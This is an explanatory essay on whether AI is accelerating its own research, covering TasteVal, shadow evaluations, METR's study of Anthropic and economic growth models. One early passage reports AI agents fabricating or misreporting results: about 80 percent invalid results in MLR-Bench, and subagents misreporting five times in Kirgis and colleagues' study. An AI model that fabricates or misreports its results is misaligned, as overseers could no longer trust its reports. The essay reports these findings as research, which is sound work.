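Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a score directly by hiding the scoring method and the data used for scoring on four of their problems, so the AI researcher had to invent its own measure of progress. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Both drops fit the pattern in the other tests, but with only four problems, neither is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

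Being quick to check can't be the only thing that makes a task easy for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, even though code is usually easier to check than a research idea.

AI agents can also report untrustworthy results when checks are weak. *MLR-Bench*, a 2025 test by Hui Chen and colleagues, had AI agents carry out research projects. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), about 80 percent of the coding agents' results were fabricated or invalid. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found that subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught every case.

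### Do the two main tests conflict?

The headline results of TasteVal and the shadow evaluations appear to contradict each other. One found that AI was more than twice as efficient as expert researchers in October 2026, and the other found that it could not write an acceptable paper in the summer.

Part of the difference comes from the models. The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5. But TasteVal also tested Opus 4.8, giving it a score to improve, and its multiplier of 0.84 was not far below the best expert attempts. The same model failed badly in the shadow evaluations, which is the best reason to think that the tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem, defined success and broke the work into single experiments. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to define success themselves, notice that a whole approach had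 failed, and start again.

Opus 5.5 would not necessarily fail a shadow evaluation, since a model that improves this quickly at designing experiments may also have become better at managing a project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A clear success would suggest that judgement improves along with other skills, while another failure would suggest a real gap between narrow and broad research skills.

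How much such a gap would matter depends on how much AI progress needs good judgement. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still chose its direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by the team that ran the shadow evaluations, accepts that AI may bring faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubts that this would lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

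Anthropic is probably right that much of the work is routine. But people still supply judgement, and if they can't do that any faster, it becomes the bottleneck. Research could then become several times faster without sustaining its own acceleration.

### Testing the loop itself

None of these experiments measures whether AI progress is self-reinforcing. Comparing AI researchers with human ones mostly gives evidence about how much more research a more capable AI can do, which is only one of the three links in the feedback loop. AI could beat every expert in TasteVal and progress could still slow if good ideas ran out faster than AI researchers improved.

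A few experiments let AI improve a part of itself. Kirgis and colleagues list the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, in which programming agents rewrite their own code and the experimenters keep the versions that score well. They also list AIDE², a system from the company Weco that improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter. Weco called it "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement". But in both, the AI changes the software around the model and does not train a better model, so the gains should shrink once the tools are good.

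TasteVal includes a small experiment on whether more thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to abandon a run. Its experimental compute then went about 1.38 times as far, but the total cost was 53 percent higher. The confidence interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there could be no true effect or a doubling. If the effect is real, AI systems doing research could partly make up for a shortage of chips by thinking longer.

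AI systems could do AI research even better if they could predict results without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half of the gap between a crude guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the recent pace, models would not close 90 percent of the gap until 2030.

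In a larger experiment, a company could randomly assign its research teams different amounts of compute, as Ho and Whitfill suggested, and also randomly assign them either its newest AI model or an older one. If the newer model speeds up research by a much larger percentage in teams with plenty of compute, then a shortage of compute is holding AI researchers back. If the percentage gain is at least as large in teams with little compute, then thought can substitute for compute to a useful degree. Whitfill and Wu could not separate these cases using data on companies' purchases, because wages, chip prices and model sizes were all changing together.

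For months, the company would have to withhold chips from teams that want them and stop the teams from sharing discoveries. It would also need a way to compare the value of those discoveries. A fair measure might be how much each team's methods reduce the compute needed for a standard training run.

To test the whole loop, experimenters would have to run it several times. In each round, an AI researcher would get the same amount of compute to improve a training method, and the experimenters would use that method to train the next AI researcher. In a comparison group, the original AI researcher would do the research in every round. The invented figures below show the improvement in efficiency per round.

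| Round | Original AI researcher throughout | New AI researcher each round, weak feedback | New AI researcher each round, strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 21% | 37% |

The first column of results falls because the easy improvements run out. Better AI researchers only slow this decline if feedback is weak, but if it is strong they more than make up for it, and progress accelerates with no extra compute. Without the second group, the experiment could not show whether slow progress was due to a hard problem or a weak researcher.

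The main obstacle to testing whether AI can repeatedly improve itself is cost. A model that is cheap enough to train repeatedly is probably too weak to do useful research, and one that is good enough takes a large share of a company's chips to train. Experimenters could save money by repeating only the later stages of training, but they would then be testing only part of the self-improvement loop, and that part might stop producing improvements long before the full loop did.

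## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies already run a version of this loop in their ordinary work, because each model helps to build the next. Their records are the most direct evidence of whether using AI for research speeds up progress, since no one else uses it on this scale. However, the companies have no comparison group.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code. It also reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

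Most of Claude's code is in addition to what engineers used to write, so writing 80 percent of the code doesn't mean Claude has taken over 80 percent of their former work. If an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024 and adds 800 now, and Claude writes 80 percent of them, the remaining 160 lines are still more than the engineer's whole output before, though some come from other automatic tools and some are Claude's work that the company's records miss. The value of the extra code depends on what it is for.

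Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. Its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

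AI also changes which tasks people take on. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. If the fixes weren't worth four years of an engineer's time, counting them as four years of output exaggerates what the company gained.

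People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work instead of their speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but increasing the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. An outside estimate from the same spring is also well below the result of Anthropic's poll. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

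All of this describes the work that goes into new models. It leaves open how much faster the models themselves are improving.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to measure that directly. Its staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees.

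METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists what the team could see, including test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records of their performance.

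METR measured progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

People who followed only Anthropic's public releases would have seen a smaller change. The company had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

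The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up at all, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice matters because a test score shows how many tasks a model solved, but not how much harder the last ones were than the first.

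Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgement draws on evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

The conclusion is somewhat more convincing because, according to Thezvi, METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi also writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR had good reason for doubt, because if ideas get harder to find, doubling the pace of research requires a remarkable increase in research inputs.

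### How a twelvefold gain becomes a twofold one

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger change than METR measured. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put so little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for the number of respondents and the wording and coarseness of the questions.

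But even if every employee were right, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes the programming 12 times as fast.

| Part of the project | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 days | 4 days |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 20 days | 20 days |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 30 days | 30 days |
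| Total | 100 days | 54 days |

The project finishes a little less than twice as fast. Even if programming took no time, the other two parts would still take 50 days.

A researcher who starts other projects while experiments run gets more out of AI than this. Each project used to take 70 days of the researcher's own time and now takes 24, so the same person can run nearly three times as many. But three times as many projects need three times as many experiments, and if the supply of chips grows more slowly than that, each experiment waits longer in the queue. One person could truthfully report programming 12 times as fast and starting three times as many projects, while getting each result less than twice as fast.

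Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and the company says its staff have far more new ideas than it can pursue. If reviewing the extra code added ten days to the hypothetical project, the project would take 64 days, and the speedup would fall from about 1.8 times to about 1.6 times.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes a good argument that these limits are less rigid than the example suggests. Kwa uses standard economic models to argue that an eightfold increase in code implies that programming agents have more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic.

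1. Suppose that programming used to take half of a researcher's time, and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions.
2. Even instant programming could then only double the amount of code, because the researcher would have at most twice as much time for the other work that has to go with it.
3. The amount of code rose eightfold, so the proportions cannot be fixed.
4. Researchers must have found ways to use more code in place of other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

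If researchers in such a model kept spending half their time programming, research output would rise with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would produce 2.8 times as much research.

The argument depends on a line of code being as valuable now as it was before 2025, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. People may be writing more code simply because it takes less effort. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If so, much of the extra code adds little value, and the proportions between *useful* code and other work may be nearly as fixed as before.

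### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score, so steady doubling produces steady progress. Compute can explain an acceleration only if it starts to double more often.

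This answers much of the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its progress, since part of that money pays for running models for customers. It does not answer the whole objection, because more compute for experiments would also speed up research without appearing in the figures for training.

Hiring is another possible cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher METR interviewed thought it was probably the biggest. Another researcher said AI let staff test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because the programming alone could take up to two days. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause later.

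The 80 percent figure is the weakest of METR's main numbers because it depends on a guess about how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI. Everyone at the company uses AI, so there is no comparison group. Even Anthropic's own staff, who know the work best, disagree about how much of the speedup AI caused.

Employees told METR that the gains so far come mainly from AI that assists researchers, and only slightly from AI that does research by itself. There were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. The distinction matters because most models of runaway progress assume that AI supplies nearly all of the research labour. Anthropic's experience shows that assistance can speed up research considerably, but people still choose the direction and check the results, and their number does not grow when AI improves.

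METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the prediction that AI researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for chips. But the finding is fairly modest, because a shortage can slow progress considerably without preventing it, and any of these limits may matter a great deal after the first year.

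METR isn't confident in the finding either, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

The index mostly contains tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it measured may be smaller on tasks that are harder to check. For the same reason, METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks.

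This limitation matters a lot for predicting whether AI will soon transform law or medicine, but less for the claim about self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of exactly such tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks than Epoch AI's, whose top end depends more on mathematics, so he would watch Anthropic's most closely for signs of a feedback loop. METR adds that real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index.

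The speedup would also be exaggerated if Anthropic's models used to improve more slowly than the industry's. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year while the industry as a whole gained 14, and that Anthropic's now gain 19. Anthropic would be improving 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry did. These numbers are invented, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate does fall to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

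Bot Mutiny summarises two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case their scores are a poor standard for judging its progress. The published evidence doesn't settle which is right, so a cautious reader should probably take 1.4 seriously as an alternative to 1.9.

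Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result, since investors tend to like rapid progress. When the study came out, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the offering as possibly the largest such sale ever. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

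However, the company's earlier statements do not suggest simple exaggeration. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

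A company can also benefit from understating how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. A company that wants to impress investors and avoid triggering its own safety rules has reasons both to overstate and to understate its figures, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the figures are too high or too low.

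The redactions are a more serious problem than the share sale. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that this leaves the public relying on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Publishing everything would have let other people join the argument, though it would not have settled it.

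Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This defence is reasonable, especially if the methods work. However, the redactions mean that outsiders can hardly examine the explanation for the trend in test scores, though they can examine the trend itself.

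### What a doubled pace can show

A single unusually good model could raise the average for a year even if progress then returned to its old pace. Thezvi allows that someone who looked only at public models could explain the recent figures as a one-time jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because they came later and continued the faster trend.

Even if the faster pace lasts, it could have several causes that would produce similar results over one year. The numbers in the table below are invented, with the old pace set to 1.

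| Explanation | First half-year | Second half-year | Next year | If staff and chips then stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single step up in pace, for example from a new training method | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | The pace falls |
| A rising pace that depends on more and more staff and chips | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3 | The pace falls |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3 | The pace keeps rising |

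The average for the first year is 1.9 in every row. METR's measurements are not precise enough to distinguish a constant 1.9 from a rise from 1.6 to 2.2, although METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months. Another year of scores might distinguish the first explanation from the other two, but not the second from the third, because those two predict the same scores as long as the company keeps hiring people and buying chips.

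There is a recent precedent for a one-time increase in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater emphasis on training by trial and error. A new method can evidently nearly double the pace of progress even when AI does little of the research. Two such increases in under two years are more suggestive than one, but each could have its own cause.

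A step that AI caused might not last either if AI stopped improving as a researcher while the problems kept getting harder. So if the pace stayed at 1.9 for several years, something would still have to be increasing the research effort, whether better AI, more people or more chips.

It would help most if Anthropic published its number of researchers and its compute for experiments every few months, along with the scores of its internal models. Others could then check whether progress was speeding up by more than these inputs explain. A slowdown in chip supply or hiring would be especially informative. If the models kept improving faster and faster despite it, that would be strong evidence that the feedback was close to the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If their progress slowed in step with the inputs, AI would look more like a very good research tool.

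Comparing companies could also help. If AI is the main cause, other companies that use equally good models as heavily should also have sped up, and those that adopted AI later should have sped up later. But one company's better method can spread to its competitors within months, so a similar trend across the industry would not by itself prove that AI was the cause.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for effects that do not depend on test scores by examining public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries in algorithms are most closely connected to the feedback loop, because some of them make AI cheaper to train or run. A rise in the number of software vulnerabilities found may show only that more people are using AI to search old code. Mathematical discoveries show that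 AI can do difficult intellectual work, but a proof about fluid flow does not improve the next model.

On the day METR's study came out, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety rules. The company wants to keep the methods behind the speedup secret, but it could publish quarterly test scores and totals for staff and compute without describing those methods.

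## Whether faster AI progress would transform the wider world

An AI company can double the pace at which its models improve while hospitals, farms and building firms operate much as before. Economists who model how much AI progress would raise the world's income reach very different answers. In one recent forecast, income grows by only 2.5 percent a year in 2075, hardly faster than today, while in another, growth becomes explosive within six years. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about work that machines can't yet do.

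### Tasks that hold back the rest

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Tractors made food cheap, so people now spend most of their money on other things, including teaching and nursing, where each worker's output rises slowly. As productivity in the fast industries rises, overall growth depends more on the slow ones. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

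*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines Baumol's observation with a model in which machines take over one task after another. Each newly automated task adds to the machines' share of the economy, but the goods that machines already make get cheaper, which reduces that share. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until almost none are left. Yet growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. When the tasks are steps in research, the essential ones that people still do can also prevent explosive growth.

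Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most models of AI research, calls such tasks "weak links". Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though the computer does them instantly.

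Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much an economy gains if machines do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts:

size of the economy afterwards ÷ size before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of present output from the automated tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the economy behaves like a journey in stages. When a stage that took a third of the time becomes instant, the traveller can make 1.5 times as many journeys, but nothing more can be gained from that stage. The table gives the size of the economy after automation as a multiple of its size before.

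| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, about a third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything, 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would make the economy only 1 percent larger, and unlimited cognitive work would make it 19 percent larger, about as much as nine years of growth at 2 percent. Even if machines could do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of the work, output would be only 3.6 times as large as before. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 percent.

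This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unlimited intelligence must mean unlimited wealth. But the cap depends on σ, disappearing if σ is 1, and economists don't know σ well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between labour and capital, while Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, reviewed the evidence and could not reliably distinguish that elasticity from 1. Neither figure is exactly σ, which describes tasks rather than whole factors of production.

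The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, but people whose work was automated could move to those tasks. If office workers retrained as nurses and electricians, the gain from automating cognitive work would be larger than 19 percent. In addition, *s* measures how people use software at today's prices, which may be a poor guide to how they would use it if it were free.

### From a larger economy to a faster-growing one

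A one-off gain of 19 percent would not be an explosion. Growth will keep speeding up only if machines keep taking over more tasks, or can replace labour so easily that the remaining human tasks no longer hold it back.

Nordhaus tested for the second possibility. If the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs is above 1, computers become an ever larger share of inputs to production, and growth accelerates because the economy can produce more computers. This can take decades. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information equipment improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeds the plotted range after about 70 years.

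Nordhaus then looked for six signs that this was happening in the United States. Productivity growth was slowing rather than rising. Only two of the signs were positive, both weakly: capital's share of national income was growing, and so was the share of capital that consists of information equipment and software. If those two trends continued, growth would reach 20 percent a year in roughly a century.

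Nordhaus's data stop in the mid-2010s, before modern language models, and extending a slow trend in a straight line will almost always put a sudden change far in the future. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies would hardly show up in such data until those companies were a large part of the economy. His tests are more useful as a list of things to watch. If productivity growth and capital's share of income both rose sharply over several years, his method would predict an earlier change.

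Jones and Tonetti instead use the history of automation to predict how fast machines will take over more tasks. They estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. On this view, automation has mattered so much because it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve at them faster.

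To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. Their estimate of the machines' advantage depends heavily on this "heroic measurement", as they call it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Their forecast has a feedback loop, since automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. As in models of AI research, the growth explodes if the strength of the loop is above 1. With growth starting at about 3 percent a year, the strength is roughly:

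(0.5% + 1.43 × yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do) ÷ 3%

In the past, that share fell by about 1.7 percent a year, which gives a strength just under 1. At that strength, income growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without acceleration. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, the share would fall by 4 percent a year and the strength would be about 2. Growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040, and income would become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

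The cautious forecast is almost exactly on the dividing line, which by this formula is a fall of 1.75 percent a year. An explosion near the line would be extremely slow, so crossing it would make little difference for decades, but a very small change in the forecast could change the long-run prediction. In the cautious case, the paths with and without some permanently human tasks also look the same for 75 years, so nobody in 2090 could tell from growth statistics which path the economy was on.

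Jones's faster forecast has also changed. The draft put growth in 2040 at almost 10 percent, but his slides for a talk in May 2026, about a month later, put it at 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than even Jones's fastest case assumes.

### What separates the slow forecasts from the fast ones

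In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek present a model in which growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5 percent of the work elsewhere. In the weak-links formula, by contrast, the economy becomes about 2 percent larger if machines do 5 percent of tasks without limit.

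The main difference is how ideas build on one another. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek treat research as a network, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and a richer economy can pay for more research. Fully automating one field can then strengthen feedback loops that were too weak to produce explosive growth on their own. Jones and Tonetti put all ideas into a single stock. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their model can't represent AI improving AI, because it doesn't distinguish an idea for a better AI system from an idea for a better lawnmower.

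Coey also doubts that research would stay spread evenly across tasks. If one task held back the whole economy, anyone who automated it would get rich, so researchers would concentrate on it. This seems right, and it weakens the case for permanent weak links more than any argument about averages does. But the researchers might not succeed. Companies have long had a strong reason to build self-driving cars, and Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

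The forecasts also start from different evidence. Jones and Tonetti base their numbers on seventy years of data, in which the last three years of AI progress carry little weight. People who think AI is another kind of automation will find that reasonable, but those who think it can do the work of a researcher will find the history of earlier technologies a poor guide to its effects. Coey admits that suggesting changes to such a model is much easier than building a better one.

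### The loop through money

Better AI also brings in revenue that can buy more chips. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, those chips improve AI through larger training runs and more research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths of these two routes and of the loop inside AI research add up to more than 1.

If the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported is correct, which is a generous assumption, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6 (9 percent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 percent). Money would have to supply the other 0.4 to reach the threshold. If chips account for two-thirds of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that each ECI point would have to increase the money available by nearly 4 percent.

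For a national economy, that would mean output growing by about 80 percent between early 2025 and mid-2026, when Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Actual growth was far lower. But AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, which is more than enough. So the loop through the companies' own budgets may already matter, though the one through the wider economy hardly does.

Two facts limit what this shows. Some of the revenue came from customers discovering models that already existed, so it doesn't measure the value of a better one. And investors, not customers, still fund most of AI companies' spending, so the loop depends partly on investors' expectations.

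The money loop also cannot run separately from the rest of the economy for long. Revenue that starts at 0.1 percent of world output and triples every year would exceed total world output in a little over six years. Long before then, AI companies would need customers whose own businesses had grown a great deal because of AI. Without those customers, AI companies could not keep adding chips, and AI research would have to keep advancing through software improvements alone.

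### How far intelligence can work around obstacles

Growth models compress a great deal into one or two elasticities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks the underlying question more directly in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei asks in the same way what an extra unit of intelligence would add to a particular kind of work, and calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence*. He lists five things that can keep them low:

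- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theorists wait for experiments;
- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead;
- people, including their laws, habits and reluctance to change;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits, except for the laws of physics, to restrict progress severely at first and less over time. For example, intelligent machines could replace a slow test on animals with a faster one on cells, or design better instruments to collect missing data. He guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speedup would be far more modest than an intelligence explosion but would still change most people's lives.

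William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so it grows fiftyfold in a century. They estimate that total AI thinking has been growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI can do research as well as people, growth at that rate would produce a fiftyfold increase in about 15 months.

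That comparison shows how quickly thinking could become abundant, but it has the same gap as the argument about a million AI researchers waiting for experiments. If laboratories and factories grow at their usual pace, fifty times as much thought will not produce fifty times as much technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse need only a tenfold speedup, so their argument holds even if bottlenecks remove most of the gain, but not if they remove nearly all of it, which is a real possibility in medicine or construction.

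In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine reasons why AI might not cause explosive growth, which they defined as growth at roughly ten times today's rate, or 30 percent a year. The reasons included regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the nine were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it. They left some questions open, including those about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

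The condition that AI replace labour *broadly* is important. An AI system that can replace a programmer but not a plumber does not meet it. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide all production into "brains" and "brawn" and treat both as essential. In such an economy, adding only brains soon leaves too little brawn for them to direct, so explosive growth needs robots as well.

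Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known case for a slow transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the changes people and organisations make to how they work. The first can progress very fast without speeding up the last. For instance, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Where mistakes can kill people, users have good reasons to wait for evidence from practice, even when a model is more capable.

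They also doubt that intelligence can achieve as much as its enthusiasts think. They expect even very capable AI to do little better than trained humans at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because so much depends on chance or on other people's choices. This limit resembles the complexity in Amodei's list. The two sides largely agree on the obstacles but disagree about how long they would last if many very capable machines worked to remove them.

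Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for institutions that are accountable to the public, weaker for new companies that can organise themselves around AI from the start, and weakest for AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately.

### What has changed so far

In 2026, AI made major progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. It resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, calls this kind of ability narrow superintelligence and expects more of it. In formal mathematics, as in chess, a machine can generate unlimited practice material and check its own results almost perfectly, without waiting for anything to happen in the physical world.

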